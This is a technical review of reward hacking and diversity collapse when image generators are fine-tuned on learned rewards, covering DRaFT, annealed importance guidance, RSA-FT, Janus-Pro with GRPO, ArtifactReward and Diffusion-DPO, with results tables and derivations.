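The exact gradient performed worst. Its terms from early steps multiply together one derivative for each later step, and these long products can grow very large. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as K increased, and that for K above 30 they were nearly perpendicular to the gradient for K = 1. Clipping the gradients reduced the difference in performance but did not eliminate it.

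Even with K = 1, tuning affects more than the last step, because every step uses the tuned weights. Clark and colleagues switched on the LoRA weights late in sampling and found that the weights had to be active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially. A correction learned from the last step evidently carries over to earlier ones, although the method doesn't guarantee that it suits them.

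Prabhudesai and colleagues object that a fixed K favors short-range effects, and their human evaluations favored the random K. When they used the full gradient, the model was generating the same image for every prompt within two epochs of training. Clark and colleagues, who clipped their gradients throughout, saw slow learning with the full gradient rather than this collapse.

### Collapse and the first remedies

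With the aesthetic reward, every gradient method that Clark and colleagues tested improved the images at first, then converged on very similar, high-scoring ones. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to deficiencies in existing rewards. Under this report's definitions, it is diversity collapse, which Jena and colleagues' lemma predicts for any unpenalized reward with a single best image.

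Other failures do suggest a problem with the reward. A model tuned on preference scores produced detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. A model trained too much on a reward for images that compress poorly filled its images with fine texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms. Training on the CLIP score raised that score but eventually degraded the images.

As a rough measure of over-optimization, Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, scored the results with PickScore, and compared three remedies:

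- LoRA scaling multiplies the learned correction by a constant below 1, giving W + αBA. The constant can be changed after training.
- Early stopping uses an earlier checkpoint.
- A KL penalty adds the squared difference between the tuned and original noise predictions at the last denoising step. Each penalty strength requires a separate training run.

LoRA scaling preserved PickScore best at a given HPSv2 score. Clark and colleagues trained their showcase model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, then multiplied the LoRA correction by 0.75. They also mixed corrections from separate PickScore and HPSv2 runs, which blended the two styles without further training.

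Randomly switching off 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units did not prevent diversity from collapsing. A bonus for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

### Measuring reward against diversity

Jena and colleagues measured these trade-offs more systematically. They tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the larger SDXL on PickScore and HPSv2, making four combinations, all with DRaFT-1. For each combination they tried eight strengths of the KL penalty, from 0.1 to 50, at a cost of 32 GPU-hours per run. In place of the exact KL divergence, they used an upper bound that adds up squared differences in predicted noise:

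β Σₜ ‖ε̂(xₜ, t) − ε̂_ref(xₜ, t)‖²

To measure diversity, they generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and compared them with the untuned model's images. One measure, recall, is the share of the untuned model's images that fall within the range of the tuned model's. Another, spectral distance, compares how widely the two sets spread in a space of image features. It ignores a shift of the whole set, so a model can change its style without penalty if its images stay equally varied.

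Unregularized DRaFT had the highest rewards but severe loss of diversity. Of the two standard remedies, LoRA scaling tended to give the better trade-off for models trained on PickScore, and the KL penalty for those trained on HPSv2. In all four combinations, the unregularized models also had lower CLIP scores than the untuned ones, which is a sign of reward hacking if prompt agreement is the gold standard.

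The best penalty strength depended heavily on the model. SDXL looked best at β = 10, while Stable Diffusion v1.4 looked best at 0.1 and broke down during training at high values. As with any training collapse, the problem must come from the optimization, perhaps from the truncated gradient or a step size too large for such a strong penalty. Jena and colleagues do not isolate the cause.

They also offer an interpretation of LoRA scaling. Suppose the training loss is approximately quadratic around the tuned weights θ*, with curvature matrix H. Adding the penalty a(θ − θ_ref)ᵀH(θ − θ_ref) moves the minimum to

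θ = (θ* + a θ_ref)/(1 + a)

which is the same as scaling the LoRA correction by 1/(1 + a). Clark and colleagues' factor of 0.75 corresponds to a = 1/3. The argument requires the quadratic approximation to hold all the way from the tuned weights to the scaled ones, which is doubtful after long training.

Jena and colleagues argue that both remedies restrain every denoising step alike, although diversity depends mostly on the early ones. Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, changes only the sampling. At each step it mixes the two models' predictions:

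ε̂_mix = γ(t) ε̂_ref + (1 − γ(t)) ε̂_tuned

The weight γ(t) falls from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end, so the original model determines the composition and the tuned model finishes the picture. This schedule gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either remedy in all four combinations, though the improvement was smaller for the models trained on HPSv2.

In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine images for the same prompt. They preferred annealed importance guidance to unregularized DRaFT for both diversity and quality, and guidance did not reduce prompt agreement. The study did not include LoRA scaling or the KL penalty, so only automatic measures support the claim that guidance beats them. The method assumes that every composition the original model might produce has a high-reward version nearby. Jena and colleagues consider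 this reasonable for style but not for errors such as a wrong number of objects, and prompt agreement did not improve much.

### Do reward gradients make hacking easier?

Many researchers suspect that reward gradients make reward hacking worse. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues proposed this in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024). *Advantage Weighted Matching* lists a higher risk of hacking as a drawback of using reward gradients, while *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the idea a hypothesis.

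DRaFT follows a reward model's gradient much as attackers often follow a classifier's gradient to make adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier changes its answer. A small change of length ρ along the gradient raises the score by about ρ‖∇r‖. A change of the same length in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about ρ‖∇r‖/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. For a 512-by-512 color image, that shift is nearly 900 times smaller. Policy-gradient methods rely on random differences between samples to find useful directions, so they should be slow to find a pattern this specific.

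A policy gradient discovers the pattern more slowly, but with enough samples it would still move the weights toward it, because both kinds of gradient have the same average. Truncation may add a real difference, because DRaFT-1 learns only from the last sampling step, which mostly changes fine detail. The relevant test is whether reward-gradient methods produce worse images than policy-gradient methods at the same training reward.

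Zhang and colleagues came close to such a test by accident. They tuned Stable Diffusion v2 on ImageReward with several methods, using the same 1.5 million prompts, until the rewards leveled off. They also had people compare the images:

| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
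| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |

DRaFT and the policy gradient reached nearly the same reward, but the aesthetic score fell with DRaFT and rose with the policy gradient. People also preferred the policy gradient's images. Zhang and colleagues show DRaFT and ReFL images with excessive detail and high-frequency noise. ReFL's aesthetic score still rose, so the score evidently doesn't reflect all of the damage.

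These results support the hypothesis only weakly. The team's own policy gradient method also trained on ordinary captioned images to limit over-optimization, and that extra training alone could explain the difference. The literature appears to lack a deliberate comparison of the two approaches at equal reward and with the same safeguards.

A newer comparison, *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), does not settle the matter because it did not compare methods at equal reward. It adapted ReFL and several methods that use only reward values to generators that need very few steps, and ran them in a shared codebase. Reward gradients were the most effective where they were available and computationally practical. Some variants that used only reward values often had larger losses on held-out measures, so such losses are not unique to reward gradients.

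Other evidence comes from changing the reward while keeping the gradient method. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by backpropagating through the last two steps. After 400 updates on the CLIP score alone, that score rose by 7.3%, while two preference scores, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. When they trained on HP instead, 90% of images beat the original model's on HP and 57% did so on HPS. When they trained on HPS, 88% beat the original model's on HPS but only 42% did so on HP.

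Ba and colleagues hypothesize that weaker reward models are easier to hack. In their tests, CLIP predicted human choices with 60% accuracy, HPS with 73%, and HP with 88%. HP and one of the two datasets behind these figures come from the same group's earlier work, so the ranking may favor HP. Still, the same gradient method had quite different side effects depending on the reward.

### Smoothing the reward

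Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tried to remove the adversarial directions without retraining the reward model. They suspected that a score is least reliable where it is sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image can lower it a great deal. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces the score of an image with the lowest score in a small neighborhood around it:

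r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ < ρ ≈ r(x − ρ ∇r/‖∇r‖) ≈ r(x) − ρ‖∇r(x)‖

In practice, the method changes the generated image slightly to lower its reward, then computes the reward gradient at the changed image. The last expression shows that this amounts to a penalty on steep reward slopes. RSA-FT also applies this idea to the generator's weights, shifting them slightly to lower the reward before computing the update.

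To test their suspicion, Kim and Sim tracked sharpness while tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K. Its correlation was −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations fit the hypothesis but do not establish a cause, because other properties of the images also change during training.

They then added RSA-FT to existing gradient methods. On the HPSv2 benchmark prompts, with HPSv2 as the training reward, the results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 included:

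| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL with RSA-FT | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone showed mild reward hacking when PickScore was the gold score, and RSA-FT reversed it. But RSA-FT also raised the training reward, and for AlignProp the increase was far larger than the original method had achieved. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better optimization rather than resistance to hacking, and these comparisons do not hold the reward equal either.

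Seventeen people compared images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, tuned with ReFL or DRTune, another gradient method. They preferred the RSA-FT versions in 57 to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and 57 to 68% for prompt agreement. Kim and Sim caution that the study is too small for firm conclusions. Their main results also leave out diversity. Smoothing probably would not protect it, because the flattened score still has a maximum.

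## Janus-Pro: similar hacking in an image model with exact likelihoods

Tuning with reward gradients bypasses the likelihood but can still ruin images. A complementary check is to tune an image generator whose likelihood is exact, such as DeepSeek's open model Janus-Pro. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, by Yunqi Hong and colleagues, examines how Janus-Pro changes when tuned on several common rewards. The tuned models produced oversaturated colors, bare scenes and malformed objects.

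### Exact probabilities for image tokens

Janus-Pro generates an image much as a language model generates text. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu et al., 2025) describes a tokenizer that shrinks a 384 × 384 image by a factor of 16 in each direction and assigns each cell of the resulting grid one of 16,384 codes. The grid has 24 × 24 cells, so an image is a sequence of 576 tokens. A transformer predicts them one at a time, from top left to bottom right, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. *STAGE* (Ma, Qiu et al., 2025) writes the likelihood of the sequence as the product of its token probabilities, as for a language model. This is the likelihood of the tokens, not the pixels, but the tokens fully determine the image because the decoder adds no randomness.

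Hong and colleagues do not name their training algorithm, but they took their prompts from an earlier project that tuned Janus-Pro with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In that project, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, generate eight images per prompt and compare each reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token of image i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. For each token xₜ, the update then increases

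min(ρₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ), where ρₜ = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / p_old(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The clipping removes the incentive to push a token's policy ratio ρₜ beyond a small range around 1. A KL penalty with β = 0.01, also computed from the token probabilities, keeps the model close to its starting point.

GRPO still shares one of DDPO's approximations, because it uses each token's ratio separately instead of the ratio for the whole image, which is their product. If all 576 token ratios were 1.01, the whole-image ratio would be about 308. The approximation does no harm when each batch is used for only one update, as in the GRPO experiments in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo et al., 2025). Using Janus-Pro therefore removes the intractable likelihood from the comparison, but not every approximation in the training method.

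### Four rewards and their side effects

Hong and colleagues trained the version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps and repeated the work with the 7-billion version. They used four rewards:

- HPSv2, the preference model.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector. In the version that Jiang and colleagues describe, the reward is mainly the share of the prompt's objects that the detector finds. If the prompt specifies a position, such as "left of", the position counts for 60%.
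- An output reward model (ORM), which is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

HPSv2 led to vivid colors, dramatic lighting and rich backgrounds, and the images became oversaturated and unrealistic. The HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose, while the detector and ORM scores clearly fell. The run's metrics began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps, where the published curves stop. If the HPSv2 score also fell at that point, the run ended in training collapse, and exact token probabilities did not prevent it.

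The detector and the ORM had nearly the opposite effect. Training with either one produced simple scenes centered on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. The score used as the reward rose, but the preference and aesthetic scores fell. This is unsurprising for the detector, which rewards recognizable objects but not convincing backgrounds. Combining HPSv2 with the detector produced steadier, more moderate gains, although the colors remained oversaturated. Detector rewards also lead to hacking in flow models, as the section on Flow-GRPO's clipping describes.

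Malformed objects appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and a prompt for a person beside a bear produced a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues interpret these defects as a shared form of reward hacking, in which the generator earns high scores without drawing coherent objects.

Their measurements support the weaker claim that the untuned 1-billion-parameter model may already make many such errors and that tuning may fail to correct them. On EvalAlign, a benchmark in which a vision-language model grades how faithful images are to reality and to the prompt, the untuned model scored 0.764. The tuned models scored 0.757 with HPSv2, 0.783 with the detector and 0.756 with the ORM. These differences are small, and the one with the detector is an improvement.

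### What image reward models miss

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images to test whether reward models detect such defects. The two images in each pair share a prompt, and human annotators judged one to be free of artifacts and the other to contain them. A scorer gets one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Clean image preferred | Tie | Flawed image preferred | Accuracy |
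|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would typically score within about 3.5 percentage points of 50%, so HPSv2's result is indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic score did worse than chance and would push a generator slightly toward flawed images, at least on pairs like these. For a prompt requesting a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPSv2 scored the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290.

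The detector and the ORM fail differently. They gave both images the same score in most pairs, but when the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three quarters of the time. In GRPO, a group of images with equal rewards has no advantages to learn from, so these scorers mostly neither encourage nor discourage defects. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to score images, also tied on nearly half the pairs.

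Preference models have another blind spot besides malformed objects. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* finds that those built on CLIP and on BLIP, a similar network, give inappropriately low scores to images with rich detail and high aesthetic value.

Blind spots also weaken the gold scores that researchers use to detect reward hacking. *GRPO-Guard* (2026), a study of flow models, combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into one gold score. On the 202 pairs, none of the three exceeded 68%, so a generator could draw more malformed objects without changing such a score much. *GRPO-Guard* also had people compare images, which avoids this weakness.

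### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to fill the gap. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an existing vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and turns the answer probabilities into a score:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The method changes only the wording of the question, not the weights of the vision-language model. At first, the question was simply whether the image had artifacts that looked unrealistic. An automatic procedure then collected labeled images that the model had misjudged, used a language model to analyze the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that led the vision-language model to assign the highest probability to the correct labels. After several rounds, the question mentioned irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and included an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic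 styles.

This required only about 200 labeled examples. But the paper doesn't describe a separate test set, so the 80% accuracy may be partly due to fitting the question to the same images used to measure it.

In the next test, Janus-Pro was trained again with ArtifactReward added to each of the original rewards. GPT-4o then graded its images on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require world knowledge. The overall score, WiScore, is weighted 70% on consistency with the prompt, 20% on realism and 10% on aesthetic quality.

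| Training reward | Realism, 1B | WiScore, 1B | Realism, 7B | WiScore, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| HPSv2 with ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| Grounding DINO with ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.630 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.485 |
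| ORM with ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.396 | 0.636 | 0.512 |

ArtifactReward raised both realism and the WiScore in every case. When it was combined with HPSv2, aesthetic quality usually fell somewhat. With HPSv2 on the smaller model, for example, the aesthetic grade fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

In the table, tuning the 1-billion-parameter model on any of the original rewards improved both its realism and its WiScore. With WISE as the gold score, those runs do not meet the definition of reward hacking, regardless of their curves on other scorers. The 7-billion-parameter model tuned on HPSv2 fits the definition better, because it scored below the untuned model on both realism and WiScore.

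ArtifactReward is another proxy, and GPT-4o may share some of its errors, so human ratings would make the improvement more convincing. A generator could also learn to produce artifacts that a fixed detector misses. *The Image as Its Own Reward* addresses this by updating the reward model along with the generator, using reference images as examples of good output. A single score for the whole image also does not show where the defect is. ARGUS, the scorer in *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026), draws boxes around anomalies in addition to scoring the image, so training can direct the reward to particular regions.

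### Other experiments with exact likelihoods

Ma and colleagues report a clearer case of reward hacking. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with GRPO on GenEval, which checks by rule whether an image contains the requested objects, colors, counts and positions. The GenEval score rose from 0.78 to 0.86, while ImageReward, which they did not use in training, fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Long runs, large learning rates and weak KL penalties often degraded the structure of the images. For instance, the model gradually lost the ability to draw bicycles.

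Ma and colleagues attribute much of this damage to noisy updates. Images for the same prompt often share almost identical regions, especially backgrounds. When one image scores above the group average and another scores below it, GRPO raises the probability of the background in the first and lowers the probability of nearly the same background in the second. Ma and colleagues reduced these updates and added a bonus for keeping the model's uncertainty close to its original level. GenEval then reached 0.88 and ImageReward 0.80. The bonus changes the objective, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise, but it suggests that optimization can damage an image generator even when every probability is exact.

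Jiang and colleagues had eight graduate students rank images from four tuned models purely on visual appeal, with three points for first place and none for last. The model trained on HPSv2, the detector and a question-answering model averaged 2.06 points. One trained on a single reward averaged 0.22, so it came last most of the time. Jiang and colleagues note that single rewards gave poor visual quality despite high benchmark scores. The ranking left out the untuned model, so it cannot show whether that model's images were better still.

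Tuning with exact likelihoods can also reduce variety. The same team measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. For ten images per prompt, the score fell from 6.98 to 6.26 when GRPO tuned only the image tokens. It rose to 8.20 when the model first wrote a text plan for each image and GRPO tuned both the plan and the image, because different plans led to different images. *AR-GRPO* (2025) also reports lower diversity, along with lower entropy, after tuning LlamaGen, another token-by-token generator.

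### What carries over to diffusion models

The Janus-Pro results show that a proxy reward can rise while other measures of quality fall, and that diversity can shrink, even when the likelihood is exact. Similar symptoms in a diffusion model are therefore weak evidence that its likelihood surrogate is at fault. If the reward is known to be insensitive to the defect, it is the first thing to suspect.

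A surrogate could still make reward hacking start earlier, become more severe or take a different form, and a study of Janus-Pro alone would not reveal this. The same symptom may also have different causes in Janus-Pro and in diffusion models. Ma and colleagues argue that token-by-token generators are especially sensitive to small changes in their distribution because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Such a generator could develop malformed objects for reasons that do not apply to diffusion models.

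The starting models also differ. Janus-Pro works with discrete codes at low resolution, and its tokenizer limits how well it can draw fine structure. Chen and colleagues report GenEval scores of 0.73 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.74 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. These scores measure whether the right objects are present, not whether they look real, so models with equal scores could start with different rates of malformed objects.

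A matched experiment would need two generators with the same training data, network size, image representation and initial quality. Both would train on the same prompts and reward with equally strong KL penalties, but one would use exact likelihoods and the other a surrogate. People would then compare the two generators' images at several levels of the proxy reward. *JanusFlow* (2024) could be paired with the original Janus, because it places a flow-matching generator inside a similar language model. But flow matching works with continuous values, so the image representation would still differ.

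It would be easier to keep Janus-Pro and deliberately add errors to the token probabilities used in training. Any extra hacking would then come from those errors, although artificial errors might not resemble those of a real surrogate. Choi and colleagues work with diffusion models instead, and change the surrogate while keeping the reward the same. A later section examines their experiment.

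## Diffusion-DPO: learning from preference pairs through a likelihood bound

The methods so far all maximize a score that a separate function gives to finished images. Direct preference optimization (DPO), developed for language models, instead trains the generator on people's choices between pairs of outputs. This leaves no reward model to exploit, but the DPO loss contains the likelihoods of both outputs, which are intractable for diffusion models. In 2023, Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO, which uses the ELBO as a surrogate. Long training with it can make images worse even as the loss improves, and a similar problem occurs in language models, whose likelihoods can be computed exactly.

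### DPO with exact likelihoods

DPO starts from the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, p_opt(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Solving this formula for the reward gives

r(x) = β log[p_opt(x)/p_ref(x)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model then relates rewards to choices. For two outputs x⁺ and x⁻ from the same prompt, it assumes that people prefer x⁺ with probability

1/(1 + exp(−[r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)]))

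Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the term β log Z, which nobody can compute, cancels. DPO puts the trainable model p in place of p_opt and adjusts it to make the observed choices probable. If x⁺ is the preferred output and x⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

L = E[ℓ(m)], where m = β log[p(x⁺)/p_ref(x⁺)] − β log[p(x⁻)/p_ref(x⁻)]

Here ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin m grows. The quantity β log[p(x)/p_ref(x)] is called the implicit reward. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, p_opt also minimizes this loss, as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Exact DPO therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, although it may have other minimizers.

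### Four substitutions

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, work through the derivation of Diffusion-DPO line by line. It makes four changes to the exact loss.

The first substitution replaces images with whole denoising paths. The reward now belongs to a path, and an image's reward is the average over the paths by which the model could have reached it. The KL penalty also compares distributions of paths. The margin becomes

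m = β E[log(p(path⁺)/p_ref(path⁺)) − log(p(path⁻)/p_ref(path⁻))]

with the paths drawn from p(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀), the model's reverse posterior. This is already a different quantity from the exact margin. For a single image, the average log-ratio of the paths equals

log[p(x₀)/p_ref(x₀)] + KL(p(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀) ‖ p_ref(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀))

so an image's implicit reward can rise when the model merely reaches it by different routes.

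The second substitution replaces the reverse posterior, from which nobody can sample efficiently, with the forward noising process q. The log-ratio for each image then becomes a difference between two ELBOs, because the terms in log q cancel:

E_q[log p(path) − log p_ref(path)] = ELBO(x₀) − ELBO_ref(x₀)

The third substitution replaces the sum over all n steps with n times the value at one random step. The two are equal on average, but the average is still inside ℓ, so using a single random step would give a biased estimate.

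The fourth substitution uses Jensen's inequality to move the average over steps outside ℓ. Since ℓ is convex, its value at the average margin is never larger than the average of its values, so the new loss is an upper bound on the previous one. One random step is enough for an unbiased estimate of that bound. A later section covers the bias that results when noisy ELBO estimates stay inside the DPO loss.

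As in the ELBO itself, each remaining term reduces to a squared error in the predicted noise. Writing e(x₀) = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² for the tuned model's error and e_ref(x₀) for the reference model's, the final loss is

L = E[ℓ(−βn wₜ {[e(x⁺) − e_ref(x⁺)] − [e(x⁻) − e_ref(x⁻)]})]

A training step adds the same level of noise to both images, runs both networks on each noisy image, and combines the four errors, without generating any images. Li and colleagues show that flow-matching models have a loss of the same form, which uses errors in the predicted velocity instead of the predicted noise.

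### A difference of lower bounds

*SEE-DPO* (Shekhar, Singh and Zhang, 2024) describes Diffusion-DPO as optimizing an upper bound on the true loss. The step that uses Jensen's inequality does give an upper bound, but the full derivation does not guarantee one, because it also replaces the reverse posterior with q, an approximation that can err in either direction.

The gaps between the ELBOs and the log-likelihoods show why:

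log[p(x₀)/p_ref(x₀)] = ELBO(x₀) − ELBO_ref(x₀) + gap(x₀) − gap_ref(x₀)

The difference between two ELBOs is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the difference between the log-likelihoods, because the gap between ELBO and log-likelihood can be larger for either term. Suppose tuning lowers the ELBO of a rejected image from −100 to −104 while the gap grows from 5 to 10. The log-likelihood then rises from −95 to −94, so the rejected image has become more likely, but Diffusion-DPO counts the four-unit drop in the ELBO as progress.

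Raising the ELBO of a preferred image guarantees a higher minimum for its likelihood, but lowering the ELBO of a rejected image does not guarantee that its likelihood falls.

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) used a difference in denoising losses to estimate the KL divergence between two models. The estimate was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence, so they took its absolute value. Part of the error came from averaging over dataset images instead of images the model generated.

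### A growing margin with worse images

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the denoising errors while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, a dataset of about 850,000 human choices between images. The margin grew as intended, but the errors increased for both preferred and rejected images. Over 2,000 steps, the samples developed oversaturated colors and texture artifacts.

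This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. Suppose the error rises by 0.02 for the preferred image and by 0.10 for the rejected one. The expression in braces is then 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08, so the margin improves by 0.08 (before multiplying by βn wₜ) even though the model now denoises both images worse. With a multiplier of 10, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. It would fall by the same amount if the preferred image's error dropped by 0.08 and the rejected image's stayed the same.

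This failure is hard to place in the three categories. It is reward hacking if the implicit reward is the proxy, because that reward improves while the images deteriorate. But the model has not found images that an outside scorer overrates, since PickScore and HPSv2 rose at first in longer runs and then leveled off or declined.

The decline is also avoidable. The released Diffusion-DPO checkpoint for Stable Diffusion 1.5 still beats the untuned model on all five automatic scorers that Fu and colleagues used, so early stopping can preserve a real improvement.

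### Limiting the influence of the rejected image

Both errors can rise because the two images share the same network weights. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected images' errors with respect to those weights. Apart from a common factor, a DPO update with step size η is

Δθ = −η(g⁺ − λg⁻)

with λ = 1 in the standard method. To first order, it changes the preferred image's error by

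−η(‖g⁺‖² − λ g⁺·g⁻)

If the gradients point in similar directions and g⁻ is large, the second term outweighs the first and the preferred image's error rises. The error cannot rise, to first order, as long as

λ ≤ ‖g⁺‖²/(g⁺·g⁻)

When g⁺·g⁻ is zero or negative, any positive λ is safe.

Setting ‖g⁺‖² = 1, g⁺·g⁻ = 1.2, ‖g⁻‖² = 2.2 and η = 0.1 reproduces the increases of 0.02 and 0.10 at λ = 1. The safe limit for λ is 0.83. At λ = 0.5, the margin grows more slowly than at λ = 1, but both denoising errors fall, the preferred image's by 0.04 and the rejected image's by 0.01.

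Computing the limit from the full weight gradients is slow, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which are simply the errors in the predicted noise. Their scaling factor is

λ_safe = (1 − μ)‖g⁺‖²/(g⁺·g⁻)

where g⁺ and g⁻ now stand for the output gradients, and μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1. They also restrict λ_safe to at most 1. The shortcut gave nearly the same PickScore as the full calculation (0.2174 and 0.2176) and reduced the time per training step from 314 to 184 seconds. But it ignores how each output depends on the weights, so the first-order guarantee no longer strictly holds.

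The table gives results on the HPSv2 test prompts. Supervised fine-tuning here means ordinary denoising training on the preference dataset, without a term that pushes the model away from rejected images.

| Method | PickScore, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.2088 | −0.047 | 0.2290 | 0.905 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.662 | 0.2228 | 0.853 |
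| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.171 | 0.2288 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safe scaling | 0.2174 | 0.621 | 0.2308 | 1.033 |

Safe scaling helped Diffusion-DPO in all four columns, though only slightly on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning also did much better than plain Diffusion-DPO, so the rejected images contributed little there. Much of the benefit of safe scaling may come from giving the rejected images less weight. Holding λ constant achieved more than half of the full improvement in PickScore, raising it to 0.2158.

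The largest effect was on FLUX.1-dev, which Fu and colleagues tuned on 186,000 preference pairs of their own. Diffusion-DPO reduced the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.23 and ImageReward from 0.99 to −0.78. With a learning rate 100 times lower, both scores stayed close to the untuned model's. Safe scaling at the original learning rate raised GenEval to 0.71 and ImageReward to 1.11. In the failed run, every automatic score fell, so the model was not exploiting any of those scorers. An intermediate learning rate might have worked for plain Diffusion-DPO, but the results do not include one.

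### The same fall in language models

Language models show a similar effect, called likelihood displacement, in which the preferred and rejected answers often both become less likely after DPO. When Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. After one step on a whole dataset of pairs, however, many preferred answers became less likely.

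They prove that if each answer's probability could change independently, an answer would become more likely whenever its share of wins in the data was higher than the model implied. At the start of training, the implied share is 50% for every answer, so an answer that always wins should become more likely. Kim and colleagues attribute the observed fall partly to similarities in meaning between answers, which make an update for one pair affect others. Fu and colleagues describe the same kind of interference between the two images of a single pair.

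Such a fall can happen even with exact likelihoods, because the DPO loss constrains only the ratios between answers that appear in the data. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected answer 0.2, and all other answers 0.4 in total. One tuned model gives the first two answers 0.5 and 0.025, and another gives them 0.04 and 0.002. Both have a margin of β log 10, so their DPO loss is identical, but the second model puts about 96% of its probability on answers that nobody compared. Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, one can scale down the probabilities of all answers in the data and distribute the remaining probability among other answers in any way without changing the loss. A KL-regularized objective with an explicit reward does not allow this, because its optimum is unique.

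Researchers can measure the fall in probability exactly for language models, but it need not make the output worse, since the probability may move to an equally good paraphrase. With diffusion models, the samples visibly deteriorated, but a higher denoising error indicates a lower ELBO, not necessarily a lower likelihood.

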